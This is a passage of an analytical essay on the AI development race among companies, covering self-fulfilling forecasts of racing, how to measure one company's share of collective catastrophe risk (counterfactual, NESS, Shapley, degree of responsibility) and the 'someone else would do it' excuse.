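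*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) distinguishes stability, which is about good predictions in hindsight, from optimality, which is "inherently a counterfactual statement". A forecaster can check stability by looking at what happened, but checking optimality requires estimating what would have happened after a different forecast.

The table's third column uses squared error as the loss. Each rival counts as 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is the average squared gap between that number and the forecast. If the forecast is 0.1 and a tenth of the rivals race, the forecast is off by 0.9 for those that race and by 0.1 for the rest, so the loss is 0.09.

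All three forecasts are performatively stable. That includes 0.5, even though repeated small corrections would move away from it, because the paper's definition only requires that no other figure would have fitted the same outcomes better. But 0.5 isn't optimal. Its score of 0.25 is the worst any forecast can get in this example, even though half the rivals race, exactly as predicted. Perdomo proved in 2025 that this can happen even to forecasts that pass very demanding tests of calibration. A forecast is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so events given a 50% chance happen about half the time.

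The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are tied as optimal because squared error is lower when outcomes are more predictable, and a world in which nearly everyone races is as predictable as one in which nearly everyone paces. To break the tie in favor of 0.1, the loss function must also penalize racing itself. Perdomo notes that a loss function can do this by scoring the outcome as well as the match between forecast and outcome. The forecaster is then trying to influence events as well as describe them, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats those as distinct aims. An outside analyst might reasonably refuse to influence the race. A chief executive influences it anyway, and where two forecasts would be equally true, they can choose the safer one without losing accuracy.

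However, the example assumes that rivals believe whatever the forecaster publishes. Suppose instead that they already expect 70% of companies to race, and that they average this with the forecast. If they give the two equal weight, a forecast of 0.1 lowers their expectation to 40%, only 10% race, and the forecast comes true. If they give the forecast a third of the weight, their expectation falls to 50%, half of them race, and the forecast of 0.1 is far too low. Only a forecast of 0.9 comes true in that case. An obscure analyst may therefore be accurate only by predicting a race, whereas a trusted executive could also accurately predict that few companies will race.

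Rivals also have more reason to react to an executive's forecast than to an analyst's, because an executive's forecast partly reflects the plans of the executive's own company.

### What can be wrong with a prediction that comes true

Most criticism of self-fulfilling predictions focuses on bad outcomes, such as a bank failure. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, looked for faults in the predictions themselves. On their account, a prediction fulfils itself when someone finds it credible enough to use, and using it brings about the predicted outcome. Unlike Merton, they don't require the prediction to have been false at the start.

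They separate three cases, each of which can occur in a race. The cases are easy to confuse because an outside observer would see a correct forecast in all of them. A forecast of racing may lead companies to race when they would otherwise have paced themselves. It may cause them to race even though something else would soon have done so, just as a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire that lightning would have started anyway. Or the companies may race for their own reasons, unaffected by the forecast.

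King and Mertens think the deeper problem is that such predictions hide mistakes, producing what they call "errors without error signals". They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software bug makes the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. The officers record more crime there, so the predictions seem to work. Another rotates different officers through those places without increasing patrols. She sees that the predictions don't match the crime figures and starts looking for the fault.

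A company that speeds up because it expects others to race is like the captain who sends extra patrols. Its rivals speed up in response, and the company concludes that it judged them correctly. It may then trust the same advisers more the following year. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. The expectation can also affect how people read the evidence. Someone who expects a race may treat a rival's large order of computer chips as proof of one, when the rival only wanted to serve more customers.

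These predictions also make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The forecaster can say they were only predicting, and the people who acted can say they were only relying on the prediction. According to King and Mertens, both are usually making a "process mistake", treating something as independent of their work when their work influences it. In a race, an analyst, an executive and a minister could each sincerely say they were only predicting or responding to what the others did.

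But a prediction can fulfil itself without any such mistake. Doctors may predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support to avoid prolonging a hopeless condition. Everyone involved understands that the patient will then die. The doctors have been open and may have acted well, but they can no longer find out whether the prognosis was wrong. Leaders who understand how their fears drive a race would lose the same kind of evidence by racing, because they would never see whether their rivals would have held back.

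A forecaster can also fulfil a prediction on purpose, but King and Mertens argue that this works only while others are unaware of it. Once everyone knows that the prediction is meant to produce the outcome, it is no longer a genuine prediction but a step towards a shared aim. This is a serious objection to an executive who announces "everyone will pace" as if it were a neutral finding, but it doesn't apply to one who openly proposes that everyone pace and explains that the plan will work only if enough companies expect it to.

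### Talk of an arms race

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government expanded the American missile force anyway, which gave Soviet planners reason to worry about a real American lead. The fear behind the mistaken prediction of a Soviet lead probably helped intensify the race.

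*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, treated the rhetoric of a race as a risk separate from those of the race itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the view that countries must give up regulation to win at AI, describes "self-fulfilling cycles" in which competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that makes countries insecure. It blames technology companies for playing up competitive fears to avoid oversight, as well as zero-sum bias, the tendency to see situations as more competitive than they are. The companies' interest in these fears is a good reason to check them, but it doesn't show that they are false.

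How much this talk matters depends on how strongly rivals respond to it. In the low-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm keeps developing whatever the other does, so *f* is flat and predictions about rivals make no difference. In the high-risk case, each firm would stop if the other did, so either prediction, "both will race" or "both will stop", can come true if both firms believe it. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said about joining a general slowdown, leading companies' predictions about one another could matter a great deal.

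In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (TIME, 2023), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, argued that one side can always win a classic arms race in theory, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. The best move also depends on how much safer a slower pace would be, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that they could sprint more carefully than he would.

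Companies are plainly racing to build AI, but *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that this may not be in their interest. Grace compares them to a group of champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but that doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize is using a bad strategy. Grace also imagines several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is not enough to make it wise.

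Grace's distinction shows that talk of a race can make only some claims true. During a bank run, panic makes it a good idea to withdraw your money, but no amount of panic makes it a good idea to pull in a Trojan horse full of soldiers. A forecast that rivals will race can therefore be self-fulfilling, while the claim that a company gains by racing with them may remain false. People often use the forecast to justify the claim. Grace warns that they also use it to justify imposing large burdens on others and giving up on coordination, because they assume that nothing will change what the other players do.

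A related assumption appears in arguments about states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes states are fairly rational and well informed about its strategic importance, since a state that was neither might not race. But a state that well informed might also understand the danger of losing control of the technology. Swoboda (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium. Both works weaken the claim that self-interest makes rivals certain to race.

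In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) make the moral objection by imagining a company that mistreats a conscious computer emulation of a human brain. The company argues that if it took the time to treat the emulation well, less ethical rivals would capture the market and treat such minds worse. Bradley and Saad say this argument has a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company acted on it, they would all strengthen the competition that each gave as its excuse. The competition would weaken if they all ignored the argument.

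Bradley and Saad rightly concede that their objection may not decisively refute the company. The objection considers what would happen if everyone ignored the argument, which no single company can bring about. A company that ignores it alone may lose the market, and whether its rivals would then do worse is a factual question. The objection is stronger against a company whose choices others copy. Bradley and Saad add that a front runner has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race. Rivals are also most likely to follow the front runner's forecasts and conduct.

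### Claims of inevitability

In January 2026, Amodei called belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, which closely matches Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Researchers who think nothing can prevent a catastrophe have little reason to try, and this makes the catastrophe more likely.

But in the same essay Amodei describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". This belief could also be self-fulfilling. If every company thinks that powerful AI will arrive whatever it does, none of them has much reason to slow down, and it arrives sooner. Amodei could answer that the technology will come eventually even if the leading companies all slow down, so calling it inevitable is true. He also writes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, and that he isn't claiming certainty about the dangers he raises. Still, whether it comes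 soon or eventually matters a great deal for safety research. Even if the technology will come some day, it doesn't follow that any company must build it this year, and a reader could easily miss that distinction.

### The case for speaking anyway

Companies would want customers and investors, and so have reason to compete, even if nobody called AI development a race. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports that companies at the frontier "are competing fiercely" because the most capable systems will be worth so much money. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one respondent predicts that competition will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. A participant who describes this competition accurately may add very little to it.

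Withholding a forecast also affects the race. If rivals already expect 70% of companies to race, that expectation stays in place, and in the example above 90% of companies then race. A published forecast of 90% would have produced the same result. Governments and the public also remain unaware of a danger they might have acted on. The self-defeating part of the warning, about how bad a catastrophe could be, can help only if somebody publishes it.

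Alarming warnings can backfire, however. Amodei thinks that some of the least sensible people dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that their calls for extreme action without enough evidence provoked a backlash. By 2025 and 2026, he writes, AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. If he is right, some warnings made governments less careful. He doesn't test this explanation in the passage, and money or rivalry between states might explain the change just as well. But the possibility is a reason to consider how people will react to a warning as well as whether it is true.

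A participant can do some of this checking before publishing. It should compare the forecast's likely effect on each audience that could change the race with the effects of silence and of other accurate ways of saying the same thing. Rivals may hear "nobody will stop" as a threat, investors as a reason to put in more money, and officials as a reason not to regulate. If it is true, an executive could instead say, "We expect our rivals to continue unless they can verify that we have stopped, and we would stop if they did." Rivals would then learn what would change the company's behaviour, and officials would learn that a way of verifying a pause would be useful.

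Checking afterwards whether a forecast changed the race is harder. King and Mertens note that a controlled study can expose a self-fulfilling prediction by including a group in which nobody uses the prediction, but a race among a handful of companies has no such group. The timing of decisions may help a little. If a rival ordered its chips and hired its staff before the forecast appeared, the forecast didn't cause those decisions. If the rival changed its plans shortly afterwards and cited the forecast to its board, the forecaster has some evidence of having influenced the race, and should not count the change as independent confirmation that the forecast was right.

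## Measuring one participant's share of a collective risk

A participant with good evidence that it influences a race must still work out how much of the risk it is responsible for. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Everyday ideas about blame offer little help because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* notes, they usually concern harm that one person causes another.

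People often blame either whoever is in charge or the whole organization. Thompson thought both approaches distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred a personal standard that considers what each official caused and willingly did. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that if we hold only an organization responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

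Describing the harm more narrowly can help. Investigators may find nobody who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but they may well find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. In a technology race, they could ask who cut short the safety tests on a particular model. But Thompson accepts that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as they fairly can, the harm may still be far greater than the sum of what the individuals did.

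In a technology race, the problem of many hands arises both within companies and between them. The three-company model treats each company as a single actor, so it shows only the problem between companies.

### Why the contributions don't add up

Suppose all three companies race, so the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The counterfactual test compares this with the risk if one company had acted differently. If one had paced while the other two raced, the risk would have been 18%, so that company adds 2 percentage points. Each of the others also adds 2, for a total of 6. But if all three had paced, the risk would have been 2%, so together they add 18 points. Testing one company at a time therefore misses 12 of those points.

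The gap comes from crowding, since each company's 2 points are calculated with the other two already racing. That is the right figure for a board that wants to know how much it would change the risk by pacing alone. It is a poor measure of how serious the companies' joint conduct is, though all three boards can truthfully quote it.

The figure also assumes that rivals wouldn't respond. If there is a 30% chance that both rivals would follow a company that paced, each company adds 6.8 points. The three figures then sum to 20.4 points, more than the total of 18, because each now includes the effect of the company's rivals pacing too.

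In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) warned against measuring a person's share of a collective benefit or harm by dividing the total by the number of people. In one of his cases, four people are ready to stand on a platform, which will raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the five rescuers split the credit equally, you would be credited with saving twenty lives by joining, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners without you, so if you joined them, ten people would die needlessly. When you are deciding what to do, the benefit or harm that counts is the difference your act makes.

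That principle has an awkward result when two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, so in this sense neither harmed him. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. To keep bystanders out of the set, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would also have lived if the two gunmen and a bystander had all acted differently, but the bystander is excluded because a change by the gunmen alone would have been enough.

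The three companies are such a group, because together they raise the risk from 2% to 20%, and no smaller group could have kept it at 2%. But there is no single smallest group that kept the risk above 10%, because any two of the three could have brought it down to 10% by pacing. Parfit saw the same difficulty in a version of the rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four.

Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind and argued that we never need to appeal to the effects of sets of acts. He considered what each gunman had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each acted wrongly because he had reason to think he was killing someone. If they had agreed to shoot together, each acted wrongly when he agreed, since that made the other likely to shoot. In the hard case, where each was certain without any agreement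 that the other would shoot, Parfit fell back on their motives.

No company in the three-company model can use the gunmen's excuse that their choice made no difference, because a company that paces lowers the risk whatever the others do. Even a two-percentage-point difference matters. Parfit argued in 1984 that a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and a 2% chance of killing that many amounts to 20,000 expected deaths.

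Whether companies act alone or together matters again if pacing does harm. Suppose each company that paces delays useful medicines, and each company's delay is as bad as 5 points of extra risk. A company that paces alone prevents 2 points of risk but does harm equal to 5, so it does better to race. If all three pace, they prevent 18 points and do harm equal to 15, so together they do better to pace. In the terms of the 1988 draft, if all three race, each acts rightly given what the others do, but the three together act wrongly. Parfit says that this sort of wrongness implies no blame. His 1984 book gives a more practical rule, that someone who could have persuaded the group to do better ought to have done so. A company in this position could defend its decision to race and still be at fault for never proposing a joint slowdown that its rivals would have accepted.

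### Three other measures

Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have devised other measures. This table compares their results when all three companies race.

| Measure | What it can settle | Result for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | How far the risk would fall if this company alone paced | 2 points |
| NESS test | Whether the company is among the causes of a risk of at least 18% | Yes |
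| Degree of responsibility | How close the company came to being decisive for a risk of at least 18% | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | How to divide all 18 points among the companies | 6 points |

Under the **NESS test** ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested this approach in 1959 as a better test for cases where several events could each have produced the outcome alone, and Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house, and each was big enough to do it alone, neither was necessary. Each fire still counts as a cause under the NESS test, because one fire with fuel and oxygen is enough to burn the house, while fuel and oxygen alone are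 not.

In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, 26 mill owners each put a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a property downstream useless. No single mill's sewage was enough to do this, and probably none was necessary. The court still held that all of them had caused the injury. The NESS test supports that result, because each mill's sewage was a necessary part of some group of discharges that was just large enough to cause the injury.

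In the three-company model, any two companies racing are enough for a risk of at least 18%, and one alone is not. Each of the three therefore passes the NESS test. The counterfactual test would identify none of them as a cause, because the risk would still have been 18% if any one of them had paced. The NESS test shows whether a participant is among the causes but not how much it contributed, so a company that did very little can count as a cause just as much as one that did a great deal. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) separates causation from legal responsibility and liability, and moral judgements need the same separation.

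Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, yet David killed her. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, thinks that equations describing how the events depend on one another can make the test precise.

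A technology race could end like Pamela's story. If one company's system causes a catastrophe, a rival's system that might have caused one a year later is not a cause of it. But the rival may still be among the causes if competition from it led the first company to release its system early.

Whether a participant counts as a cause can also depend on what options the participants had. Halpern discusses two polluters who discharge 15 and 13 units of waste, where 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only discharge all 15 units or none, the smaller one is not a cause. If the larger one could have discharged only 4 units, the smaller one is a cause, because its 13 units would then have determined whether the injury occurred. So the more finely a leading company can control its speed, the harder it is for a small rival to claim that it played no part.

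Burman (2022), in *A New Causal Pathway for Recovery in Climate Change Litigation?*, proposes a proportional version of the NESS test. A company whose emissions were too small to be necessary for a flood would still count as a cause, but would pay only in proportion to its share of the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. When Burman wrote, no court had made an emitter pay damages for a climate-related event. In one case he followed, a Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the German energy company RWE for just under 0.5% of the cost of flood protection, matching RWE's estimated share of emissions. A German appeal court dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the risk to his house was too small, though it accepted that large emitters could be liable in principle.

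Emissions suit this method because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it. Nobody has a comparable unit for a technology race. Computing power is an incomplete measure because a company can also add danger by alarming its rivals or publishing a technique, and neither takes much computing power.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure a person's degree of responsibility by how close they came to being decisive. The score is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. Someone who isn't a cause scores 0.

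These scores are not shares of a total. The six winning voters in the 6–5 vote have scores that add up to 6. A company's score also depends on which outcome one chooses to explain:

| Outcome when all three race | Other companies that must pace before one is decisive | Each company's score |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of at least 10% | Two | 1/3 |
| A risk of at least 18% | One | 1/2 |
| A risk of at least 20% | None | 1 |

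A company could therefore lower its score by describing the outcome loosely, and its critics could raise it by describing the outcome exactly. The measure can also give participants of very different sizes the same score. Halpern points out that a voter with one vote and a voter with 1,000 both score 1/2 if the larger voter could have split his votes. He considers giving the voters different weights, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

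Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they knew, or should have known, before acting. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Racing companies are in a similar position before a disaster, since none of them knows whose system will fail.

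This measure is narrower than moral blame because it leaves out intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether dropping the bombs was wrong, one also has to consider what else he could have done.

**The Shapley value.** In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a total so that the parts do add up to it. If the three companies start racing one at a time, the first adds 8 points, the second adds 8 and the last adds 2. There are six possible orders, and each company comes first in two, second in two and last in two. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all six, (8 + 8 + 2)/3 = 6 points. The three shares add up to the full 18 points.

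This is a reasonable way to divide shared costs, such as those of a safety programme that the companies ought to fund together. It would mislead a board deciding whether to leave the race, because leaving would lower the risk by 2 points, not 6. It also leaves the 2% risk in the model's first row unassigned, even if that risk comes from the same companies' earlier work.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a participant. Suppose that none of the companies can race without the same chip supplier, and treat the supplier as a fourth participant. If it joins first, it adds nothing, and if it joins after one, two or three companies, it adds 8, 16 or 18 points. Its average contribution is 10.5 points, and the companies' values fall from 6 points each to 2.5, even though they have done nothing differently.

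### How people divide responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether people reason in any of these ways. In *Spreading the Blame* (2010), Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had people play a game with three computer players, in which everyone counted the triangles in complex diagrams. Each participant played under one of three rules for combining the four answers into a group result. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was. The ratings varied with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the other models.

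Halpern notes that Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued in 2012 that people also consider how many ways someone's action could have become decisive. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013), the same three researchers found that responsibility ratings depended both on whether a player turned out to make the difference and on how important that player had seemed before anyone acted.

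If people judge companies as they judge players, they will hold a leading company highly responsible even when its choice changed little, because the company looked important from the start. But these experiments show how people assign responsibility, which is not always how they should. A counting game also has a clear result at the end of each round, whereas a race may go on for years before anyone knows how dangerous it was.

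### Responsibility without a measurable share

In February 1945 more than a thousand British and American bombers attacked Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the raid in *Complicity* (2000) because so many airmen took part that each one's contribution was close to nothing. He argues that people who intentionally take part in a group's action are accountable for the harm it causes, however little difference they made themselves. On this view, each airman is accountable for the harm done in the raid because he meant to do his part in bombing the city.

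This fits work inside a company well. An engineer who trains part of a model intends it to become part of the finished product. If making that product is wrong, the engineer shares in the wrong, though how much they are responsible for may depend on how closely they were involved.

Kutz's account fits rivals less well. The crews that bombed Dresden followed a common plan, whereas racing companies are competing, and none intends to do its part in raising the total risk. Kutz himself treats pollution by people who aren't acting together as a harder case.

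The political theorist Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that many people contribute to without a common plan. Her main example was the clothing industry, in which shoppers, retailers, factory owners and officials all help to keep sweatshops going, mostly while obeying the accepted rules. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Young contrasts two models. Under a liability model, we identify the wrongdoers and tend to excuse everyone else. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility, separate from blame, to work with others to change it.

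Young suggests four criteria for deciding who should do more, none of which requires a figure for anyone's share: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. A chief executive has a lot of power over a technology race and usually gains a lot from it, which is what Young means by privilege. Investors may gain as much but have less power. Members of the public have a strong interest in change because they bear the risk. People who are already organized have collective ability, so researchers with a professional association may be able to do more than the same number of strangers.

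In a foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's keeping blame out of her model of responsibility. Nussbaum argued that people who have had a duty for years and done nothing about it are surely to blame. The objection seems right, and it applies to executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Others can fairly ask these executives what they have done about that risk since.

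Thompson would make such duties more definite. He wants investigators to study past failures mainly to prevent new ones, and then to name particular people to watch over an organization's structure and recommend changes. If those people neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contribute to the next failure. He criticizes the September 11 commission for avoiding names. It complained that "information was not shared", which didn't help anyone work out whose job needed to change. An AI company could name the person who must speak up when competition has made its schedule unsafe.

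### Liability for a rival's crash

The Delaware Supreme Court considered a car race in *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968). Two young men were speeding along a public road when one of them hit an oncoming car. The other, Ronald Bierczynski, stopped without touching it. A jury found both drivers negligent, and the court upheld the verdict against Bierczynski. It held that everyone who races on a public highway is liable for injuries the race causes to people who weren't part of it.

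Two drivers can race without a spoken agreement. In an example from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, one driver tries to overtake another, who speeds up to prevent it. They race side by side for a mile until one of them hits a third car, and both are liable. Under the traditional rule, the injured person can claim the full amount from either driver, so nobody has to measure each driver's share first.

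In a technology race, as in a street race, each participant goes faster because the other does. A company that speeds up can usually foresee that its rivals will too. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of it in conflict, even unintended ones, unless they take steps to make those uses less likely. A modest extension of this argument would make a company partly responsible for a rival's foreseeable haste, although it has less control over a rival than over its own product.

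The analogy is weaker in other respects. The court could treat racing as negligent in itself because a street race does nothing for other road users, but AI development may bring large benefits, so taking part isn't obviously wrong. A race between two cars also ends when either driver brakes, whereas in the three-company model the risk is still 18% after one company drops out. Proof would also be harder, since a company can always say it would have released its system on the same day without competition.

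Courts have been more cautious about criminal punishment. In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned a driver's manslaughter conviction after the man he was racing swerved into the path of a truck and died. The court required a more direct causal link for a criminal conviction than for a damages claim, and the dead man had chosen to race. Most people an AI catastrophe would affect have not chosen to race, so they are more like the people in the Rogers car.

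### When no harm follows

Even if all three companies race, they have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If they are lucky, it is not obvious whether they have wronged anyone.

Suppose someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say this wronged the stranger, but it is hard to say what the stranger lost. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, while Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, has denied it. John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) argues instead that risks can take away people's safe options. Someone who hides a trap on a path has made the path unsafe, even if nobody ever steps in the trap.

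Parfit discusses the related question of blame by imagining that he is running upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath. He feels that he has merely been negligent if the baby is all right, but has done something terrible if it has drowned. Parfit thinks we should resist this feeling, because luck can't affect what a person deserves. He also doubts that anyone deserves blame at all. If he is right about luck, executives who race recklessly are equally blameworthy whether or not harm results. Someone who thinks that results matter could blame them less when no harm results, but would still have reason to blame them for being reckless.

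In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Without this exception, the right would forbid most of ordinary life, including driving to work. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from having roads.

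An AI race could meet this condition only if the people exposed to the danger gained enough from it. Better medicines might reach almost everyone, but the profits go mainly to owners and staff, and a 20% chance of catastrophe is far larger than the risks of driving. Each company might argue that the benefits it offers justify its own 2 percentage points of that risk. But the public faces the whole 20%, and Hansson's condition applies to the system that produces it, so a company can't meet the condition by justifying only its own share.

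## Testing the excuse that someone else would do it

A company that can't justify its share of a risk may deny having any share, arguing that another company would have taken its place. Individuals use the same defence. In May 2023 Hinton said he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He repeated the point to Ben Lazarus of The Spectator, calling it "the standard excuse".

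Written out as an argument, the replacement excuse has five steps:

1. If I don't do this work, someone else will.
2. If someone else does it, the results will be no better than if I do it.
3. So my doing it doesn't make the results any worse.
4. If an act doesn't make the results any worse, the results can't make it wrong.
5. So the results of this work can't make it wrong for me to do it.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. They can doubt that someone else would take the participant's place, or that the replacement would do as much harm. They can also hold that taking part in a harm is wrong even when it makes no difference to the outcome. Many executives say instead that a replacement would do more harm than they do. This is the safer-participant argument, and it needs different evidence.

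Hinton calls the argument that someone else would do it an excuse. People who make an excuse normally admit that they did something wrong and ask to be blamed less. But if this argument succeeds, the results are no reason to blame the participant at all.

### Whether someone would step in, and how soon

A company can't excuse its work merely by pointing out that rivals are already doing something similar. In the three-company model, a company that paces alone still lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. That reduction disappears only if the company's absence draws in a fourth company, or if its staff, customers and investors move to the other two and speed them up enough to cancel it.

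The excuse is more often true of people in ordinary jobs. If an engineer turns down a post that has fifty good applicants, one of the others will probably take it. Someone with a rare skill can't assume that anyone else would do the work.

Hinton estimated his own importance in a 2025 interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, but without him "things might have been delayed a week or two", because many others were working on similar ideas. He also said that 20 or 40 years ago perhaps a hundred people in the world were doing such work, so each had a reasonable chance of finding a good idea. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because losing one of the best researchers in a field that small could plausibly have delayed progress by months or years. Hinton may be right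 anyway, but modesty and self-interest would both lead him to give a low estimate.

Even if someone else would certainly take the job, finding that person takes time. Suppose a whole project can't proceed without a researcher's work, and the company would need four months to find someone else who could do it. By taking the job, the researcher brings the result forward by four months. Amodei and others who argue that extra time would greatly reduce the risk can't dismiss those months as insignificant.

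Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and that the benefit grows evenly over the year. A four-month delay would then cut the chance by 3.3 percentage points, more than the 2 points from pacing alone. Even a two-week delay would cut it by about 0.4 points.

The expected delay can also be much longer than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a replacement arrives in four months and a 10% chance that nobody manages the work for five years. The expected delay is then 9.6 months, and 6 of those months come from the outcome that the participant dismisses as unlikely.

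However, delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the time. If Hinton's early research had come two weeks later, research on AI safety would probably have started two weeks later too, so nobody would have been safer. Extra months help more once safety researchers have dangerous systems to study and are short of time. The excuse is therefore weaker for someone who speeds up a race today than for someone who did basic research decades ago.

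People can also underestimate the delay if they judge it by how quickly rivals catch up. Rivals may copy a new technique within months of its release, but by then they know that it works. Without that knowledge, they might have taken years to try it.

### When everyone cites everyone else

In October 2016, British members of parliament debated suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations that it had used British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would rapidly fill the space Britain left (Falk, Neuber and Szech, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, 2019). Ministers in those countries could have said the same about Britain. Each might have been right, yet if every Western supplier had stopped, none would have filled the space. Hinton made a similar prediction about AI when he told Lazarus that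 if the West paused, "China wouldn't pause."

A common answer to such excuses is "What if everyone did that?" Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, doubts that the question helps. He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

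It would be bad if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but the philosopher David Lyons argued that a fair version of the question "What if everyone did that?" must include everything about the act that affects its results. We should therefore ask what would happen if scientists took such jobs whenever equally qualified people would otherwise take them. The same research would go ahead, as the scientist said.

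Other philosophers have tried to limit what the question "What if everyone did that?" may include about other people's behaviour. Glover objects that such limits can lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because all would be well if every country did, and its enemies might then destroy it. He would set the question aside until someone finds a version that avoids such results.

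Glover is right that the question can't show that each company ought to stop alone. But the companies could also stop together, and the replacement excuse is no objection to that. If three companies each say they race only because the others would, all three have a reason to negotiate. A minister who expects other countries to take over an arms contract can likewise propose a joint embargo and see how they respond.

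Such proposals may well fail. Juvshik, in *AI Has a 'Free Rider' Problem*, compares a voluntary pause in AI research to paying for a subway. The whole city benefits from the subway, but each passenger saves money by not paying the fare. Similarly, a company that keeps working while others pause can get ahead of them and still benefit from their caution. Juvshik concludes that goodwill isn't enough and that governments need rules they can enforce at home and across borders.

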